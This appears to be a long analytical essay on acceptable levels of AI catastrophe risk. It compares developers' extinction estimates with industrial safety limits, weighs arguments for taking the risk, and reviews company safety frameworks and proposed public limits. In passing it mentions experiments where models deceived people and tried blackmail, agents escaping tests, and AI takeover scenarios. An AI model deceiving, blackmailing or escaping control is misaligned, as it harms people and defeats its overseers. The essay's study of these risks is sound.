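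Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* pointed out that the figure was Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's. He later said that the risk from existing models was low. Nearly all the danger he sees therefore comes from systems that nobody has built yet, so companies could still decide not to build them.

Better-known people had already given similar estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists several, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found the field. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company SpaceXAI, has put the risk as high as 20%. Researchers call such an estimate a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* warns that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human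 control.

The estimates also cover different periods. The last column of the table spreads each one evenly over its period.

| Speaker and setting | Figure | Outcome | Period | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, to Axios, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Cannot be calculated |
| Hinton, as reported in August 2026 | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | 30 years | 0.35% to 0.74% |
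| Hubinger, on X, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 1.05% |
| Paul Christiano, at the Hinton Lectures, November 2026 | "Maybe 20 percent" | People are dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | 1 year | 20% |

Christiano's yearly figure is 57 times the lower end of Hinton's range, although news reports say both men put the odds at between 10% and 20%. Hinton's estimate has since moved closer to Hubinger's. In September, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*).

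Journalists often drop the conditions when they repeat a figure. Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had joined its board in September, also put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" in his lecture, but only if developers built AI as quickly and in the easiest way they could. Wilkins (2026) quoted him in full in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, but began the article by suggesting that a coin toss might be the best odds available over the next year or so. Christiano had given those odds for the most reckless course, and the quotation includes no date.

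A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* similarly changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade". If the same 10% risk were confined to the years before the end of 2030, the yearly risk would be about 2.4%, more than double what his wording implies.

Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, declined to give a number. She told *Fortune* that such estimates were "just guessing", though the risk was "not zero" (Basir, 2026, *Can AI cause human extinction?*). Hinton has similarly told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Other guesses are even further apart. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

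Ibrahim's answer of "not zero" avoids false precision, but it covers both a one-in-a-trillion chance and a one-in-two chance, so nobody can compare her view with a limit. With Hinton's wild guess, people at least know what they would be disagreeing with.

### Ten per cent over ten years

Hubinger's figure can be set beside the British limits for industrial plants, taking it as exactly 10%:

1. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years leaves a 90% chance of surviving them.
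2. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving one year is 0.9^(1/10), or 98.95%.
3. The yearly risk is therefore 1.05%, or about 1 in 95. Since the catastrophe would kill everyone, this is also each person's individual risk.
4. HSE's upper limit for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. The figure is about 105 times higher.
5. The level at which a risk becomes broadly acceptable is 1 in a million. The figure is about 10,500 times higher.

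With 8 billion people alive, a yearly risk of 1.05% means 84 million expected deaths a year. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so this risk is far above even the death rate from disease, which Starr used as a yardstick.

The comparison is imperfect because Hubinger's figure is a personal guess. A nuclear operator's estimate also involves judgement, but it draws on records of how often pumps and valves fail, and an inspector can check it. Gold (2026), a software engineer, objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Gold thinks that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate. Axios noted that inside a laboratory the same number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

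Spreading the risk evenly over ten years is also artificial. Hubinger considers today's models low-risk, so he presumably expects most of the danger later. If there were no risk in the first five years, the risk in each of the last five would have to be about 2.1% to give the same total.

An activity that just met the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would have about a 0.1% chance of killing a given person over ten years. Hubinger's guess for AI is 10%, so it would have to be a hundred times too high for AI to meet the limit. Even a sceptic who gives him only a 5% chance of being right, and otherwise assumes no risk, would estimate the risk at 5% × 10% = 0.5% over ten years, five times the limit.

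Anyone could misuse that argument by inventing a catastrophe and demanding the same 5%, so the sceptic has to ask what evidence supports the guess. Hubinger can point to his team's experiments, in which models have deceived people and tried blackmail in simulated settings, and to the agents that escaped from tests in 2026. This is evidence that developers do not fully control their systems, but much weaker evidence that a system could kill everyone. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

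The calculation can therefore help check whether a speaker's views are consistent, but it cannot show that AI breaks a limit written for power stations. A speaker who sincerely believes there is a 10% risk and wants development to continue at full speed must either accept far more risk than any safety regulator would or think that stopping would be more dangerous.

### Naming a price

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is one of the few speakers who have said how much risk they would accept. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes his argument from 2023. Aaronson called the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from AI that person's "Faust parameter", after the scholar who made a bargain with the devil. He put his own at 2%, and would not consider a smaller chance of AI wiping out humanity a good enough reason to stop developing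 it. He argued that many other things threaten humanity even without advanced AI, and that the hope of AI saving people from them justified accepting a 2% risk.

Aaronson's 2% is a risk threshold, whereas Hubinger's 10% is only an estimate of the risk. Anyone who accepted both figures would have to conclude that development should stop, because the estimated risk is five times the limit. Spread over ten years, 2% is a yearly risk of about 1 in 500, which is twenty times HSE's limit for the public.

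Aaronson's reason also depends on how much AI would reduce other dangers, which nobody knows. If those dangers had a 5% chance of destroying humanity, accepting a 2% risk from AI would make people safer overall if AI cut that chance to 1%, but less safe if AI cut it only to 4%. AI might also increase some of those dangers, such as engineered diseases.

Häggström began his reply by imagining a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead starts to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compared this to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release GPT-5. He noted that in Altman's case nobody knows the probability of disaster, far more is at stake, and the people at risk are not asked, as the taxi passengers are. He thought all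 three differences gave Altman more reason for restraint than the driver.

The possible benefits of AI are also much larger than five minutes, so the argument about the stakes is less one-sided than he suggests. In late 2025, Anthropic commissioned a YouGov survey that asked almost 52,000 Americans about their hopes for AI. Curing diseases such as cancer was the most common answer, with 48% naming it among their three biggest hopes, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Somebody who expects AI to lengthen lives might accept a large risk for purely selfish reasons.

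Suppose that people care only about how many more years they can expect to live, and that AI either kills them at once or gives them extra years. The highest risk they should accept is as follows:

| Years left without AI | Years added if AI goes well | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 5% |
| 40 | 20 | 33% |
| 10 | 20 | 67% |

In the second row, for example, a 33% chance of death leaves a two-thirds chance of living 60 years, which averages 40 years, the same as without AI. People who agree on the risk can therefore disagree about whether to take it, depending on their age and what they expect medicine to achieve.

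This reasoning gives no weight to anyone else, including children and people not yet born. It also compares building AI now with never building it, when the more likely alternative is to wait. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so a five-year delay means just under 4% of people die before any cure arrives. If the delay cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, it would be narrowly worth it for the average person, though an 85-year-old might still prefer to hurry.

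### Häggström on releases and consent

A limit on the risk from each release can also fail because companies make many releases. Häggström pointed out that if a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new model from a competitor. After 35 releases, each with an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of survival is 0.98^35, or about 49%.

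This objection applies to anyone who uses Aaronson's figure as a test for individual products, but not to Aaronson himself, who proposed it for AI development as a whole. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each would have to stay below 0.06%. Aviation regulators can divide up a total this way because one authority approves the whole aircraft, but no authority divides risk among rival AI companies. The total would grow more slowly if the releases shared a weakness, such as a training method that works for all of them or for none, because surviving the early releases would then be a sign that the later ones are safe.

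Häggström is more cautious about consent than his taxi analogy suggests. Patients can refuse a medical treatment, but if everyone could refuse a large engineering project, hardly any could go ahead. Without that right, some people bear a risk they never agreed to. He concluded that informed consent in the medical sense does not suit decisions of this size. He asked instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, and in 2025 he saw neither condition being met.

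Häggström would not state his own Faust parameter, saying only that it was far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he judged to be well into double-digit percentages. That range could contain almost any limit a regulator has used. He was firmer about the burden of proof, and wanted developers to show that the risk was small before releasing a model.

Häggström quoted OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which said the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". OpenAI released the model anyway. Häggström likened this to the request for further work in the physicists' report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But that report came after the first bomb test, whereas OpenAI published its reservation when it released the model.

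### If we don't, somebody worse will

Coxon described a different reason for taking the risk. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Coxon is a critic of the company, which might describe its reasoning more favourably. The argument still deserves an answer, because even someone who considers a 10% risk unacceptable could accept the argument if the risk would be higher without Anthropic.

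Suppose a careless company's superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful company's would have a 10% chance. If the careful company builds one first and the other company stops, the careful company's participation halves the risk. If both go ahead and the dangers are independent, the total risk is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%, compared with 20% if the careful company had stayed out. As with nuclear and coal plants, the safer option helps only if it replaces the more dangerous one. A company that claims its participation reduces the risk needs evidence that it is displacing its rivals or making them more careful.

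On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for companies to deliberately slow the growth in AI's abilities. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all endorsed the idea, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an essay on a British blog. Their endorsements are some evidence that Anthropic can influence its competitors. If the leading companies can agree to slow down, each also has less reason to say that it must race because the others will not slow down.

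### Officials who waved the warnings away

On 10 September, reporters asked President Trump whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He worried instead that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win, and said it led China by about a year.

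He went further some days later, speaking by phone to the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. IBTimes UK reported that he told the audience AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He also said that "we have to be careful", but that this did not mean stopping an industry. In Dallas he had said that he was not worried, but he told the summit that there was nothing to worry about, a claim about the size of the risk for which he gave no evidence.

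Calling the warnings a "hoax" also implies that the people giving them are insincere. They did have interests at stake. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and Axios reported that some people saw Hubinger's post as calculated fear marketing. Others suspect that large AI companies talk about danger to attract regulation that would keep out smaller competitors.

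Coxon's conduct is hard to fit into that account. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he said he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees at AI developers were generally more concerned. They may all be mistaken about the danger, but people who give up money over it probably believe it is real.

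Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, gave the Pentagon's response on the same day as Trump's remark in Dallas. He told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" of fears about lost jobs and the end of humanity. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reported that he thought the free market, cooperation between companies and engagement with the government could mitigate the potential harms.

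Michael's first point explains why people might be afraid but is irrelevant to whether they are right. The free market is a poor safeguard against extinction in particular, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. A company worth $2 trillion could lose at most $250 for each person alive. Michael was also a party to a dispute with Anthropic, which was suing his department after the department rejected the company's safeguards on military use and declared it a supply-chain risk.

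He took smaller dangers more seriously. By November he was vice-chair of the president's AI task force, where he discussed progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. So the administration was preparing for AI agents that escape human control while the president denied that AI would ever take over. An official can hold both positions without contradiction, but someone who heard only the word "hoax" would not have guessed that the administration was making these preparations.

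### A worried minister

In late 2026, Times Radio asked Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, about an expert who said that the possibility of human extinction kept her awake at night. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied, according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. Earlier that week Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had read MPs a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, warned that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

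These statements avoid the mistake British ministers made over beef, because neither man claimed more certainty than he had. But Narayan went straight on to argue for building AI in Britain. He said countries can mitigate its risks in the long term only "if you build this stuff here, shaped by our values". Britain had failed to do this in the last wave of technology, he said, and was now "beholden to companies elsewhere".

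That is a good argument about dependence but a weaker one about extinction. A government has more power over a company on its own territory, and Britain had recently lacked that power when Anthropic did not give its latest model to testing bodies outside the United States. But a British superintelligence that escaped control would be as dangerous as an American one, and another national contender could speed up the race. Burnham's own proposal for internationally recognised guardrails deals with that danger more directly.

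Trump denied the risk and Narayan said it worried him greatly, yet both concluded that their country should build AI. Neither said how likely a catastrophe would have to be before he would want development to stop. Without such a threshold, the public cannot tell how much a minister's worry affects what the government will allow.

### Does repetition make the figures normal?

Wilkins argued that Christiano's actions undermine his words, asking why he sits on OpenAI's board instead of "ripping the wires out of the walls" if he believes that AI could soon kill or enslave his audience. On this view, a speaker who says "20 percent" and goes back to work teaches the public that reasonable people live with a 20% risk. Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, in which case passengers would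 expect Boeing to stop building it.

Christiano's staying on the board is weak evidence that he finds the risk acceptable. A director who thinks a company is dangerous can argue against its riskiest plans, and would lose his vote by resigning. Christiano also sits on the board's safety committee. But the public cannot see how he votes and may draw Wilkins' conclusion.

These numbers were already ordinary within the field. Axios described an online panic after millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely debate the odds of extinction. NASA's staff had similarly used "acceptable risk" as an everyday phrase. Marks's observation about senior employees suggests that familiarity has not made them complacent, but people can stay concerned about a danger and still get used to working with it.

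The September warnings provoked resistance outside the field. Coxon's post had more than 170 million views within about a week, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* reported that two parents at a school hockey match approached Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, and asked him "What is going on?" Altman told his employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work.

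Disclosure alone does not explain this reaction. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 why he had lost faith in OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma warned that the world was in peril when he left Anthropic in February 2026, but neither had a comparable effect. By September, people had also seen news about escaped agents all summer, and many Americans already disliked the data centres being built near them. A number may provoke resistance mainly when people have other reasons to believe it.

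SmarterArticles made the most direct case for normalisation, claiming that in September Americans' belief in the danger rose while their behaviour stayed the same. The evidence establishes neither part of this claim. In a YouGov survey in October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a Politico poll of 13 to 15 September 2026, 63% saw at least a "moderate" risk of this. But the questions differed, and people can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely. Only 37% in the later poll called the risk significant or destruction almost certain.

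As evidence of how people behaved, the essay cited a February protest in London that drew about 300 people and a March Gallup survey of national worries that did not include AI among its 16 topics. Both took place months before the warnings that people had supposedly ignored.

Polls that repeat the same question are better evidence, and they moved very little:

- **Reuters/Ipsos:** 39% said on 17 to 20 September that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With 1,277 respondents, and assuming a similar number in August, a change of up to about 4 points could be chance.
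- **Quinnipiac:** 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Neither question mentions extinction, so people could have become more worried about that without changing their answers. Over a longer period, concern has grown. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reported, from Pew Research Center surveys, that the share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. Developers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe circulated during those years without making the public calmer. But the main fear in Pew's surveys was losing jobs, and in Anthropic's survey a rogue AI destroying civilisation was the least common fear, at 27%. The trend is therefore weak evidence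 of how people respond to a p(doom).

Growing use of AI is not good evidence that people accept its risks either. About half of American adults had used a chatbot by 2026, up by nearly 50% since 2024. Even a frightened person has little reason to stop, because quitting alone would mean losing a useful tool and would do nothing measurable to prevent a catastrophe.

Many of the president's own voters seem to disagree with his denial. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) divided the Politico results by how people had voted in 2024. Among those on the right, 61% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 72% on the left. The gap was wider on whether to pause AI, which 44% on the right and 58% on the left wanted. Politico asked these questions only once, so the results cannot show whether Trump's words had any effect, unlike the phone data from Brazil, which could show whether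 Bolsonaro's did.

Testing normalisation properly would require an experiment. Researchers could tell one random group that a developer puts the risk at 10%, tell a second the same thing and add that the developer is continuing its work, and tell a third nothing. If the second group later found the risk more acceptable than the first did, that would support Wilkins's argument. If the second group was angrier than the first, disclosure would be working as its defenders hope.

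### What the polls say people want

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of other countries, the priority Trump gave in Dallas.

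These answers cannot be turned into a limit on acceptable risk. One person might want a slowdown because of a 1% chance of extinction, while another might think the chance is 20% and want to carry on for the sake of new medicines. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival, but this doesn't show how much risk they would accept. A pollster would have to ask them that directly, as Fischhoff and colleagues did for other technologies. The answers might be unreliable because nobody has experienced the danger, but the developers' estimates are unreliable too.

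The same poll gives one reason to doubt that a developer's example will persuade the public to accept a 10% risk. Only 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down.

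## How the accepted level of AI risk is written into company policies and law

Sixteen companies, including the leading AI developers, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable general-purpose AI). Each company promised to set and publish its own thresholds at which a severe risk from its models would be "deemed intolerable" unless safeguards reduced it enough.

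The companies could choose what their thresholds would measure. According to Koessler and colleagues, the options in the text include a model's capabilities, an estimate of the risk, the safeguards in place and the setting in which people use the model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27 countries and the European Union also announced in Seoul that they would define thresholds before the next summit, in Paris.

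### Why companies chose capability thresholds

Most companies set capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model reaches a given level of ability. Anthropic and OpenAI had published such policies in 2023, so later signatories could copy them. Ability is also much easier to measure than risk. Testers can check whether a model can plan a chemical synthesis or break into a protected network, but the chance that somebody will use it to kill thousands of people also depends on attackers and defences that the company cannot test.

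The drawback is that a company can follow such a threshold exactly without ever saying how much risk it accepts. Suppose that a company will release a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but only if its filters stop 99% of the people who try to get that help. The number of attacks to expect still depends on how many people try:

| | Few attackers | Many attackers |
|---|---|---|
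| People who try in a year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share who get past the filters | 1% | 1% |
| Share of those who then succeed | 1% | 1% |
| Expected attacks | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 10 years |

The company complies in both cases, although the risk in the second is a hundred times higher. If an attack killed 100 people, even the risk in the first case would be a hundred times the upper line in the British nuclear regulator's draft. The company has not said whether it would accept either risk, and it may never have calculated them.

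Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too lax, but it can also make it too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model or society may have good defences. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds work poorly for some harms. For example, testing what a model can do will not reveal whether employers who use it will violate people's rights.

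### What the companies' frameworks contain

The documents that companies published after Seoul have various names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed the twelve that existed then. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the commitment but published nothing.

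Assessors from SaferAI scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria they had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: finding risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governance. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency. A firm commitment ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

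Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision any competitor had written for each criterion would have scored 54%, so most frameworks fell well short of what companies had collectively put in writing.

Setting a risk tolerance, which means stating the most risk a company will accept, was among the weakest areas. No company scored even 25%, and only three scored above 10%:

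| Company | Score for setting a risk tolerance | Harm the framework describes | Probability the company would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | Named outcomes in each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale scams | Not stated |
| OpenAI | 16% | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Not stated |
| xAI | 13% | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Not stated |

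These three companies at least described the harm they wanted to prevent, and two of them put numbers on it. A reader still cannot tell which company is stricter. xAI's description covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's, but OpenAI would be far more cautious if it accepted only a one-in-a-million chance of thousands of deaths while xAI accepted a 10% chance of 100. xAI also did not state how much risk of losing control over AI it would tolerate, although this danger is behind most of the developers' public estimates of catastrophe. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk of AI pursuing its own aims because it regarded its thresholds for that risk as exploratory.

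Hardly any company explained how it set its risk tolerance. Only Google DeepMind scored above zero for seeking outside guidance, receiving 10% for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums.

The scores measure what companies have put in writing, so a company with careful staff but a thin document would score badly. Meta scored slightly higher overall than Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a rating that also counts research and conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The benchmark comes from earlier work by SaferAI's own researchers, and SaferAI had helped G42, the company from the United Arab Emirates that came third, to write its framework. These limitations do not affect the main finding about risk tolerance, because anyone can check the twelve documents for a probability.

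The best provisions on governance would together score 75%, but the best on analysing and evaluating risk would score only 39%. Companies can copy audits and risk committees from banks, but they have no tested method to copy for working out the chance that a model causes a catastrophe, which may be why the probability is missing.

### The case for limiting risk directly

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting a limit on risk itself. It would apply directly to harm, which is what the public cares about, whereas a capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. Stating the limit in expected deaths or dollars would also make different dangers comparable. A company with separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may unknowingly accept ten times more risk from one than from the other, and misallocate its safety budget as a result. A risk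 limit would oblige the company to act on its risk estimates. Engineers could choose any safeguard that met the limit, so regulators would not have to write rules about techniques that might be obsolete in a year.

They object to such limits mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. AI has caused few large accidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why the systems fail. The necessary information is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might want to attack and how vulnerable the targets are.

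Analysts can split a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one, as nuclear engineers do, but small disagreements then multiply. Koessler and colleagues mention five stages of a biological attack: having the idea, acquiring the material, growing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Suppose that cautious and optimistic experts put the chance of success at each stage at 50% and 10%:

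- cautious: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = about 1 in 32
- optimistic: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000

The experts' estimates differ by a factor of five for each stage and by a factor of more than 3,000 for the result. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the choice of expert would decide whether the company could go ahead.

A company would also have a reason to prefer optimistic risk estimates. If it sets its limit in advance, it can't adjust the limit to suit a product, but it can still adjust the estimate. If its staff halved their figure for each of the five stages, the overall estimate would fall 32-fold, though no single change would look outrageous. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage to a different assessor and involving outsiders. This would make deliberate adjustment harder, but it would not help if all the assessors made the same mistake.

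A limit on AI risk would also have to specify which harms count and over what period. Developers sometimes compare AI to electricity, because nobody blames electricity suppliers for everything people do with it. A limit that covered only one year might exclude a biological weapon that takes three years to build. The limit would also have to add up separate dangers. American regulators used to limit the risk from rocket launches to 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total.

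Regulators would not settle the accepted level of AI risk by copying a limit from elsewhere, because existing limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the yearly probability that different authorities accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

Their compromise is to use risk limits to help set capability thresholds. A company states the risk it will accept, maps the ways a model could lead to harm, and then identifies the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. The threshold would be only as reliable as this analysis, so the uncertainty would remain. But outsiders could see what risk the company meant to allow, and challenge either the figure or the reasoning that connects it to the threshold.

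### Proposals for a public limit

Two later proposals would give the decision to someone other than the companies. Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in February 2025 that industry should not set intolerable-risk limits alone. They pointed out that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poor one. They wanted limits for eight kinds of risk, including weapons, loss of control, discrimination and economic disruption, and wanted developers to prove that their models stayed within those limits. They cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such limits.

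They also wanted a margin of safety. If society decides that AI must never copy itself without permission, they argued, the threshold should sit several levels of ability below that point, because tests can miss what a model can do. They preferred setting "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for better data.

Yet their recommended threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is again a capability. A model should not be substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and manuals. Their examples of probability limits use a letter instead of a number, such as a "z%" increase in the likelihood of losing control. They said they were offering a template, not setting the limits. That is consistent with their view of who should decide, but it leaves their proposal, like the companies' frameworks, without a stated level of acceptable risk.

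Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, proposed that a public authority set an acceptable failure rate for a particular kind of AI system and specify the conditions in which the rate applies. Engineers would then test the finished system to see whether it meets that rate. The authority would make the value judgement and the engineers would do the measuring, much as Chauncey Starr thought they should.

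The test can be run without access to the system's inner workings. An engineer feeds in thousands of slightly altered inputs, such as camera images with small random changes, and records how close the system comes to a wrong answer each time. The engineer then fits a bell curve to these measurements and calculates how often an error should occur. This requires far less testing than counting failures alone, which would take about three million inputs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than once in a million inputs. Mantel and Bryan used similar reasoning in 1961 to estimate cancer risks too small to observe in mice.

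Levy and Perl demonstrated the method on an automatic braking system. They also cite a comparison with exact calculations on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, in which the estimates were within 1%. If that means one percentage point, the estimates are far too coarse to verify a limit of one in a million. The method also assumes that near misses follow a bell curve, which can fail to hold, for example with language models.

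More seriously, the test covers random errors but not deliberate attacks. It could suit a car that has to recognise pedestrians, but it would not measure the chance that a terrorist talks a chatbot into helping, or that an AI agent escapes from its developer. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the field still had no agreed method for estimating such risks. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a system that people use for almost anything. If an authority set a limit on catastrophic risk now, it would have no accepted way to tell whether a model complied.

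### Limits that depend on competitors

Some companies have made their thresholds depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it would not apply if a competitor had already released a model with the same dangerous ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all had provisions that let them consider how much risk they would add to what others had already created.

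There is a sensible argument for judging a new AI model by how much risk it adds to that of existing models. A company that withholds a model prevents little harm if attackers can use an equally capable one. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe. An AI company that allows slightly more risk than its competitors raises the baseline for their next models. If each new model were 10% riskier than the last, the tenth would be about 2.6 times as risky as the original model. Ziosi and colleagues call this gradual increase a "boiling frog" problem.

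Companies can also rewrite the thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and the final framework in August omitted those thresholds. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by a model's ability to speed up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version replaced this with a substantial acceleration over "historical rates" and gave no number.

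Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may simplify a public document while improving its internal practice, or may find that an early threshold made no sense. xAI's draft was also not final policy. But neither company explained its changes well enough for outsiders to rule out a less flattering explanation, and xAI removed a threshold that a model had already passed.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

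Anthropic explained its decision to weaken its policy. The version in force from May 2025 committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". If it could not meet the required standard, it would pause training more capable models and, as a last resort, withdraw a model already in use. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

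On one reading, the limit on acceptable risk drifted. A promise to stop matters most when a company has strong reasons to continue, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition was strengthening those reasons. People who had trusted the company because of that promise could no longer rely on it.

On the other reading, the change followed from reasoning already in the policy. The earlier version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. The policy also allowed amendments if the board approved them and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, was consulted. Anthropic published its reasons at length, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as an example of how to change a framework openly. Anthropic was also still willing to stop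 after dropping the pledge, as it showed by pausing some of its riskier training that August.

The first reading is right that the commitment became weaker. Nobody can establish whether Anthropic also began to accept more risk, because it had never put a number on "acceptable levels". If the old policy had allowed a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe and the new one 1 in 1,000, anyone could have seen that the limit had risen tenfold and asked the company to justify it.

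### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI's framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at the Critical level if it lacked adequate safeguards. It described the security measures for High models in detail, but not those for Critical models. OpenAI's leadership made the final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, but the board could reverse them.

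In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing it. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

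The policy arguably worked as intended. OpenAI tested for a dangerous ability, stopped some work when it suspected it had found one, and kept the ability from most users. The framework required stronger safeguards for Critical models but never permanently banned them, and OpenAI judged that it had the required safeguards.

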